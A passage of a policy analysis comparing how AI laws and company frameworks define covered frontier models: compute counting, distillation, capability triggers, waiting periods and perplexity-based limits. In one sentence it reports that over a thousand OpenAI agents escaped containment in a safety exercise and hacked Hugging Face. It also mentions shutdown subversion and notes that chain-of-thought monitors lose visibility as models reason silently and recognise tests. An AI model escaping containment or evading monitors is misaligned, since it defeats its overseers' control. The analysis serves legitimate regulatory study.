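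SB 53, which California enacted a year later, removed this condition. Its count starts with the original training run and adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, even if that model was below the threshold. The word "material" could still cause disputes, because the definition sets no minimum percentage or amount for a material modification.

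New York's legislature tried to go further and cover distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the RAISE Act as passed also applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. A student that used 2 × 10^25 operations to learn from a teacher above the threshold would have cost about $14 million, so the Act as passed would have covered it.

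Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, and left a definition that follows California's. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The distillation clause was more specific than most, since it gave both a definition and a dollar figure. Without it, New York has no express rule for a student model that uses little compute of its own.

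### Rules for deciding what counts

A word like "cumulative" leaves developers to decide which operations belong in the total. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues proposed counting an operation by default if it contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they would count computation that either updates those parameters itself or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

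The second question matters most for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The JRC rule counts the search too, because the program generated each position using the model as it stood at that point in training, and the positions would have been much less useful for training a different model.

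For the same reason, Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation, and the Commission did not adopt their exclusion for private data. They also differ from the Commission on how to count compute when a developer builds one large model out of several existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a single network that sends each piece of text to the most suitable parts. The study would count 10^25, the compute of the largest component, since combining models may add little new ability. The Commission's guidelines would count all 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that their approach could let a developer hide compute in this way, and they would reconsider it if developers began to do so.

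Each developer would report two estimates of the total. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of the rated speed that they achieved. The model estimate multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in its training and then by six, because for each token, every active parameter takes two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

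The regulator would then take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. When two estimates differ by that much, their geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one. The study's annex, however, recommends the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower than the geometric mean. In a close case, the choice could decide whether a model crosses the American threshold. If the estimates were 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.12 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be 1.004 × 10^26, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 0.998 × 10^26, just below it.

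To save paperwork, the last rule lets a developer leave minor operations out of its detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. The limit is 20% because that is slightly more than the uncertainty that remains after averaging. But leaving operations out can only lower the count, whereas measurement error can also raise it.

The Commission's guidelines also accept any estimate that the provider honestly believes to be within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

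### Adjusting the count for efficient methods

Counting all training computation still gives every operation equal weight, although some methods produce more capability per operation than others. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a separate adjustment for each of four such methods.

They would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They want to spare the thousands of people who make minor changes. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

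They derive the 15% from a scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. On their reading, multiplying compute by k multiplies loss by k^−0.15. They put the standard deviation of the measured loss at about 1%, so they look for a 2% fall to be 95% confident that the extra training has improved the model. Solving k^−0.15 = 0.98 gives k = 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. This is a 14.4% increase in compute, which they round up to 15%.

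This derivation leaves out the Chinchilla formula's constant of 1.69, the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Extra compute shrinks only the rest. For the Chinchilla model itself, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 can shrink. Cutting the total by 2% means cutting that 0.25 by about 16%, which takes roughly three times the compute. But well-chosen training can have large effects with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. The 15% figure is better defended as an administrative convenience than as the point where new abilities appear.

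Their illustration also contains an error. They state that under the 15% rule, the US threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Adding 15% brings that model to only about 1.7 × 10^25. It would need another 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times its original training computation, to reach the threshold. A 15% addition is enough only if a model starts at about 8.7 × 10^25 or more.

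Their second adjustment concerns model reuse, which includes distillation and two related ways of training a new system with help from an older one. One remedy they offer is to cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. In one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5, while another model they cite took 50 times less compute than its teacher. The first remedy avoids having to pick a factor, and New York's deleted clause took a similar approach.

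Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a finished model and training the larger result, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. In published experiments, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore set the American threshold for expanded models at 5 × 10^25, or at 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. But a regulator would have to find out how a developer built a model to know which threshold applied, and the developer could dispute whether its method counted as expansion.

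For the fourth adjustment, they would convert unusually heavy computation per answer into an equivalent amount of training, based on estimates that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference computation can replace about two orders of training computation. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per answer, and its developer raises this to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four. They add two orders to the training total, which gives 10^26. That result could still be right for general abilities, which they say usually stop improving after two or three extra orders of inference. But the gains continue for mathematics and coding, and they give no conversion for four extra orders.

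This adjustment would be awkward to apply even with a better conversion table. Users can often choose how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be below the threshold on one setting and above it on another. A regulator would have to count the highest available setting, and someone with a copy of the model's parameters could run it for longer than that setting allows.

### One model under every rule

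Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it and train it with reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how each rule would apply to this model.

| Rule | Compute counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's advice | 9 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | Unclear |
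| EU AI Act | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above 10^25, as the base already was |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 9 × 10^25 | Not covered, because the base was not covered |
| SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | Not specified | Probably not covered: about $77 million of compute, against a minimum of $100 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered |
| Erben and colleagues | Possibly only 9 × 10^25 | Possibly below 10^26 |
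| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above 10^26, because the addition is 22% of the base |

The later training makes no difference in Europe because the base is nine times the European threshold. If both amounts were a tenth as large, the base would be below the threshold and the later training would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above it.

The JRC result comes from the 20% allowance. The later training is 18% of the total, so the developer could certify it as minor and report only the 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues expect the hardware estimate to reveal omissions of this kind, since it normally includes all the computation the chips performed. But their rule averages the two estimates, and the geometric mean of a hardware estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 and a model-based estimate of 9 × 10^25 is 9.95 × 10^25, still just below the threshold. The regulator would have to notice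 the gap between the estimates and ask about it, and a 22% difference is well within the range the study found to be normal.

In the worst case, the allowance could hide a true total of almost 1.25 × 10^26. Drafters could remove this advantage and still keep paperwork down by assuming that any developer who uses the allowance has used all of it. They would divide the reported figure by 0.8, so 9 × 10^25 would become 1.125 × 10^26. A developer who thought this unfair could produce the detailed count.

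The outcomes change if a second company does the later training on a model it has downloaded. Its 2 × 10^25 operations are 22% of the original training computation, less than a third, so under the Commission's guidelines it does not become a provider. If it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 operations instead. Its training is six times that limit, so it does become a provider. A company that knows less about its base model therefore faces a stricter limit, which at least gives it a reason to find out how much computation the original training used.

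In the scaled-down version of this case, nobody would owe the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission stepped in. If the original company used 9 × 10^24 operations and the second added 2 × 10^24, the finished model would exceed the European threshold, but the original company would not have crossed it and the second would not be a provider. Erben and colleagues had recommended requiring notification whenever the original training and the later work together exceed the threshold. In California the second company would probably escape too, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use.

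### Repeated small additions

A percentage limit can also fail as small additions accumulate. Suppose a developer trains a model further five times, each time adding 14% to the compute so far. If the regulator judges each addition separately, none counts, because each is below Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% limit. Together they multiply the total by 1.14^5, or about 1.93. A model that began at 6 × 10^25 would reach almost 1.2 × 10^26 while its official count stayed the same.

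Pistillo and Villalobos anticipated this by applying their limit to the total, and SB 53 does so with the words "any subsequent". The Commission's rule for modifiers has no such wording. If five companies in a chain each added 33% to the training compute of the model they received, the total would more than quadruple without any company passing the one-third limit. The Commission could prevent this by measuring every addition against the first model's compute and keeping a running total, but each company would then need reliable records from those before it.

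### Separate caps on total training and post-training

The strictest proposal based on counting comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The team proposes an international agreement that would cap a model's total training at 10^24 operations and its post-training at 10^23. The total cap is ten times lower than the European threshold and a hundred times lower than the American ones, and nobody would be allowed to exceed it. The model in the table would use 110 times the total cap and 200 times the post-training cap.

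Without the second cap, a developer could stay within the total cap by pre-training a model with 3 × 10^23 operations and using another 7 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, which may add more capability per operation. The second cap also limits how much training anyone can add to models whose parameters are already public. Developers trained many of these with more than 10^24 operations before any agreement existed, and no treaty can undo that training.

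Separate caps for pre-training and post-training require a boundary between them, and developers would have a strong reason to dispute it. A company could mix worked solutions and examples of careful reasoning into its pre-training data, call the whole run pre-training and use up to 10^24 operations on material that would otherwise fall under the lower cap. The Commission's guidelines define a large pre-training run by its purpose of building general capabilities from a large amount of data. That wording would not obviously exclude such a mixture. The agreement would need to define post-training by the kind of data or reward the developer uses, whatever the developer calls the stage.

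Caps this low also give up an advantage that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, which is that rules based on it affect only the richest developers. At the prices they use, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 and 10^23 about $70,000, which universities and small companies can afford. Inspectors would therefore have far more runs to find. Better algorithms would also let developers do more each year within the same limits. Partly for that reason, the MIRI team would restrict some kinds of AI research as well as the size of training runs.

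## The case for triggers based on what a model can do

A company can train a student model with 2 × 10^25 operations on the outputs of a much stronger teacher and stay below the thresholds in California and New York. If the threshold were instead the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, a student with that ability would cross it however little compute its training used. So would a model given that ability by any other method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold also keeps its meaning as algorithms improve.

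This argument is sound for abilities, but regulators have to work from test results, which depend on the set-up. A model that fails a task when it answers at once may complete it when given an hour to reason, a search engine and the ability to run its own code. If the law required tests of the bare model only, developers could shift their effort to tools and reasoning time. The 1930 treaty similarly classified *Mogami* by the guns it carried at the time. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring testers to use the strongest set-up a customer could assemble for a stated sum, including further training if customers can do it.

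Timing is harder to fix, because test results come too late to protect a training run in progress. Testing every model is also expensive. For these reasons, most legislators who care about capability have kept compute as part of the rule.

### Three ways to write the trigger

A law can make capability the only trigger, so that duties apply to any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size. Alternatively, it can apply when a model meets either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. Or it can use compute only to determine which models must be tested, and base any further duties on the test results.

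The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, uses training compute almost purely as a screen. A system would come under federal evaluation if its training took more than 10^26 operations, as Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai* explains. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. California's SB 53 also screens by compute, but developers above its compute threshold write their own capability thresholds.

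To see what each design misses, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year. A dangerous ability is present in 12 of the 20 models above the compute threshold and three of the 980 below it. Each test costs $500,000 and is always right, though real tests are not. Under the either-or design, the regulator also spot-checks the 30 models below the threshold that look most suspicious and finds two of the three dangerous ones.

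| Design | Tests needed to decide coverage | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models under full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability alone, everyone tested | 1,000 ($500 million) | 0 | 0 |
| Compute or capability | 30 ($15 million) | 1 | 8 |
| Compute as a screen | 20 ($10 million) | 3 | 0 |

A trigger based on capability alone gives the best results, but it requires testing every model, and most of the cost would fall on small companies and universities with harmless models. A legislature could drop the universal test and rely on developers to report dangerous abilities they find, but that would give developers who prefer not to know a reason not to look. The either-or design imposes full duties on eight harmless models because their size alone is enough to trigger them. The screen requires only a test for those eight, but it misses every dangerous model that a developer made cheaply.

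Those low-compute models matter most for migration to uncounted methods. If better distillation raised the number of small dangerous models from three to 30, the screen would miss all 30, and the either-or design would miss nearly as many unless the regulator also made many more spot checks. A second, lower screen for the most worrying kinds of training helps, but only with dangers the drafters have already thought of. President Biden's executive order, for example, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

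### Where the EU AI Act fits

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is legally a presumption about capability, although it is stated in compute. Article 51(1) puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also put a model in the class by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

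The Act therefore puts a model in the systemic-risk class based on either its capabilities or its training compute, and the provider can rebut the presumption based on compute. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations that matches the best models in the world is legally in that class, and its provider must notify the Commission even though the presumption does not apply. The weakness is that such a model may go undetected. A provider below the compute threshold has no clear duty to run the tests that would show its model qualifies, so much depends on whether the Commission notices.

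The Commission weighs seven criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the European market, and the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Only one of the seven criteria concerns tested ability, and none refers to a specific danger. This breadth makes the annex hard to sidestep, because the Commission can still consider a model's benchmark results and customers if the developer cuts its compute. It also lets the Commission designate a popular model with modest abilities, which a small company cannot easily predict.

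Another weakness is the definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, because that bar rises as the best models improve. A model might give a novice real help with a pathogen and be among the best in the world when it is released. Two years later, a copy made with a tenth of the compute may be well behind the leaders. The copy would not have "high-impact capabilities", although it would be as dangerous as the original was. The Commission could still designate it for its impact.

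The EU also has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one with a new provider. The Commission's guidelines use their one-third compute limit to decide this. A companion to the compute study by Erben and colleagues, also published by the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting a modified model as new if it behaves differently enough from the original.

Average scores are a poor measure of such a change. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and fine-tuning makes it get 150 of those wrong and 150 others right, its score is still 700 although 300 results have changed. A regulator would have to compare the two models answer by answer and then decide which differences matter. Training a model to reply in formal Dutch changes every answer but adds no risk. Training it to stop refusing dangerous requests may leave its score on a knowledge test unchanged, and developers can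 do this with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third rule does not cover that second change, but a behavioural rule would. However, a behavioural rule requires somebody to test both models, and nobody will do that for tens of thousands of minor variants.

### How companies write capability thresholds

Company frameworks contain the most detailed capability thresholds so far. The frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so their drafting is easy to compare.

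Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities. The baseline is the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computation by nine (three times the hardware and three times the efficiency), a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

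OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 has a lower threshold, which a model crosses when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. A model crosses the framework's higher threshold when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

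Anthropic's figures have already tested this wording. The company reported in August that its acceleration was below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its numbers. In the policy's own example, that would be a 76-fold increase in a year, where the threshold is 81-fold. It would be far below OpenAI's factor of five, though OpenAI measures from a different starting point. It might well be "substantial" under Google's threshold, but Google would decide that itself.

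A numerical threshold gives outsiders something specific to dispute, but it did not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of July had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, while agreeing that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. A day later, the company declared in a securities filing that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the policy allows the threshold to be met on the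 basis of expectations. Acting on a forecast gives earlier warning than waiting for proof, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement because the company redacted some of the forecasts.

A legislature that copied Anthropic's wording would also copy a gap in it. The doubling counts only if AI automation plausibly accounts for much of it. Growth in staff or computing power doesn't qualify, so a company that doubled its pace by buying three times as many chips would not have crossed the threshold. This condition makes sense if the worry is a loop in which AI improves itself, but it makes the threshold depend again on the developer's method, which a capability threshold was supposed to avoid.

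Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is better drafted in that it measures models against a fixed date, a feature legislators could borrow. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, where "otherwise" means in a world with no AI better than the models of 2023. OpenAI similarly compares a novice's prospects with what they would be using the tools of 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model would be compared with its predecessor and might add only a little, so a long series of small steps could reach the dangerous ability without any one model crossing the threshold.

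Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The consequences of crossing one have also changed. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, so the threshold worked as a conditional cap. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone, so for Anthropic by itself the thresholds are now mostly triggers.

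### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed turning some of this into federal law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five elements, two of which rely on capability. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer produces a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that time nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The other would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh's newsletter commentary on the plan, *AI* (2026), the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

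The waiting period suits the migration problem because it applies however the developer made the stronger model. It also limits one use of a model, which is easier to accept than a ban on building it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a forecasting model, have wide ranges, and rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

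The proposal applies to "significantly" better models, so a developer could avoid it by improving its models in smaller steps. Suppose the agency defines that as 10% better than the developer's previous model on some agreed scale. Four successive internal models, each 8% better than the last, would bring a 36% gain without triggering a waiting period. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period. The second model would then be almost 17% better than that baseline and would trigger the wait.

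The starting date needs equal care. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes wording under which the period begins "after training each model". A developer under that rule could save a copy of a half-trained model that already beat its predecessor and use it for research while training continued. Starting the period when any saved version first passes the reference level would prevent this. The exemption for safety work also leaves a loophole. Parekh reports that Anthropic will still use new models for safety and security during the 14 days. A better method for checking a model's answers can serve safety and also supply the reward for the next round of reinforcement learning.

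Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, finds 14 days absurdly short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and rivals. By Lifland's estimates, even 14 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

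Lifland is much less keen on blocking models at capability thresholds, and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. The disagreement is about which weakness seems worse. Officials can check compute, but developers will find ways to get more from each operation. Developers cannot get around a well-drawn capability line so easily, but every decision to block a model would depend on a contested judgement about its risks. Lifland accepts that such judgements are unavoidable and still wants the government to have the power to make them.

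### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with a bill that would cap AI capability. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke or tried to circumvent the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

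The words "can easily be modified" would have covered *Mogami*. They prevent a developer from stopping just short of a forbidden ability and leaving customers to add the rest. But the summary doesn't define "easily" with a figure, and a court would need one, such as a maximum cost for the modification.

The bill also covers systems less capable than superintelligence. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from frontier systems. The summary's examples are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Common Dreams reported that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. Existing systems have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company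 Hugging Face, an attack Sanders cited when announcing the bill.

Sponsors who want a pause may intend to reach current systems. But an ability is difficult to remove when it has legitimate uses. A model that can find flaws in a network for the company that owns it can also find them for an intruder. A threshold based on the ability alone therefore covers both the security product and the weapon, and legislators who want to keep the product would have to regulate access to it and the safeguards around it.

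### Abilities that nobody listed

A list of dangerous abilities has the same problem as the 1922 naval treaty, which capped battleships but not the number of cruisers. Any ability missing from the list is unrestricted, and developers can shift effort to it without intending to evade the law, because they improve whatever customers will pay for and the law doesn't restrict.

Anthropic's table shows how this happens even to careful drafters. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage their surroundings, and one for automated research. None specifically covers helping people carry out cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for that. The research threshold names energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.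 A model that transformed weapons design but did little for AI research would meet the threshold's description, yet the company's tests might not detect this.

SB 53 has a similar limit. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it counts only incidents that come about in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. People using a model to manipulate a financial market could cause far more than $1 billion in damage in a way that is hard to fit under any of the law's categories.

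A residual clause would keep the required size of harm but not limit its causes to a closed list. It might cover a model if any of its abilities, named or not, makes an incident of that size substantially more likely than it was with the AI systems of 2023. Keeping 2023 as the baseline would catch small increases in risk that add up over time. To prevent the agency from using the clause to regulate anything it chose, the agency would have to identify the ability, publish its evidence and hear the developer before full duties began. If the agency found the same ability in several models, it would add that ability to the list of named abilities to give later developers notice.

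Developers would reasonably complain that they could not tell in advance whether a residual clause applied to them. That uncertainty is tolerable under a trigger, because the worst an honest company would face is an unexpected round of tests and reports. It is not tolerable under a ban that carries a 20-year prison sentence, because people must be able to recognise a crime before they commit it. A ban would therefore have to name the abilities it forbids. The residual clause could then let the agency order tests, or a temporary halt, when a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that the ban did not mention.

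## The proposal to cap how well a model predicts text

A count of training computation does not capture improvements in training methods, and tests of a finished model come too late to affect how a developer trains it. Pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting text, partly avoids both problems. Almost any improvement in training lowers it, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits based on this measure.

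### What log-perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a pre-trained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers run the model on text they kept out of its training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. They then take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign and average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity.

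Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The four errors are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. A better model that gave the same tokens 60%, 50%, 90% and 20% would have a loss of 0.73. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which is 3.2 for the first model and 2.1 for the second. The first model's predictions were therefore as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

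Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes pre-training as building a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. In his view, pre-training produces most of a model's intelligence, and the other training methods mostly harness it.

If two developers each use 5 × 10^25 operations, their compute counts are the same, but the model trained on better data will usually have a lower loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of the public data and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, their combined effect equals that of about 44 times more compute, but none of it would show up in a compute count. The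 experiments used at most 10^19 operations, so the factors may differ for large models.

Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because a model trained on text that resembles the test will predict the test better without being more capable in general. A legal limit on loss would have the same problem whenever developers trained on different data.

### Pachocki's common limits

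Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

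These steps are larger than they look, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will type and so no model can bring the loss to zero. If the unavoidable loss were 0.50 (an invented figure), the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be more than a third of the loss that training could still remove at 0.91.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, the researcher David Manheim (2026) quotes the proposal that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After each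 milestone, developers would move on to the next limit.

OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Pachocki also expects models in the next range to be better at recognising tests. Another reason to use loss is that models do not reach a maximum score on it as they do on benchmarks, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

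Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would rather never build it than give up human control. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. But log-perplexity has no natural human reference point. Somebody would have to decide which value corresponds to a system that people can no longer oversee, and that value would change as monitoring improved.

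### METR's reading of the curve

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the 13 figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fits two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026, leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

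The multiple depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten. The earlier line also averages over an uneven period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then barely moved for almost three years. It adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

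In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. In March 2026 it finished a model that Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up, and progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

When a limit would take effect depends on the explanation. OpenAI's unreleased model of November had a loss of 0.732. At METR's recent rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, they would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in almost two and a half years. Governments would have a reasonable amount of time to negotiate a limit at the earlier rate, but almost none at the recent one.

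Anthropic's figures show a milder acceleration than OpenAI's. The Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for the company's best unreleased model in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April and 0.043 a year since, so the rate roughly doubled. METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

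General capability scores show no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers proposed a reason in a note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Apart from loss, models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and improvements in this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from reasoning until late 2025 and more from pre-training since, with the total gain staying fairly steady. If so, the same fall in loss brings different amounts of capability in different years, and a limit on loss set in one year will correspond to a different level of capability in another.

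### Gains that a loss limit would miss

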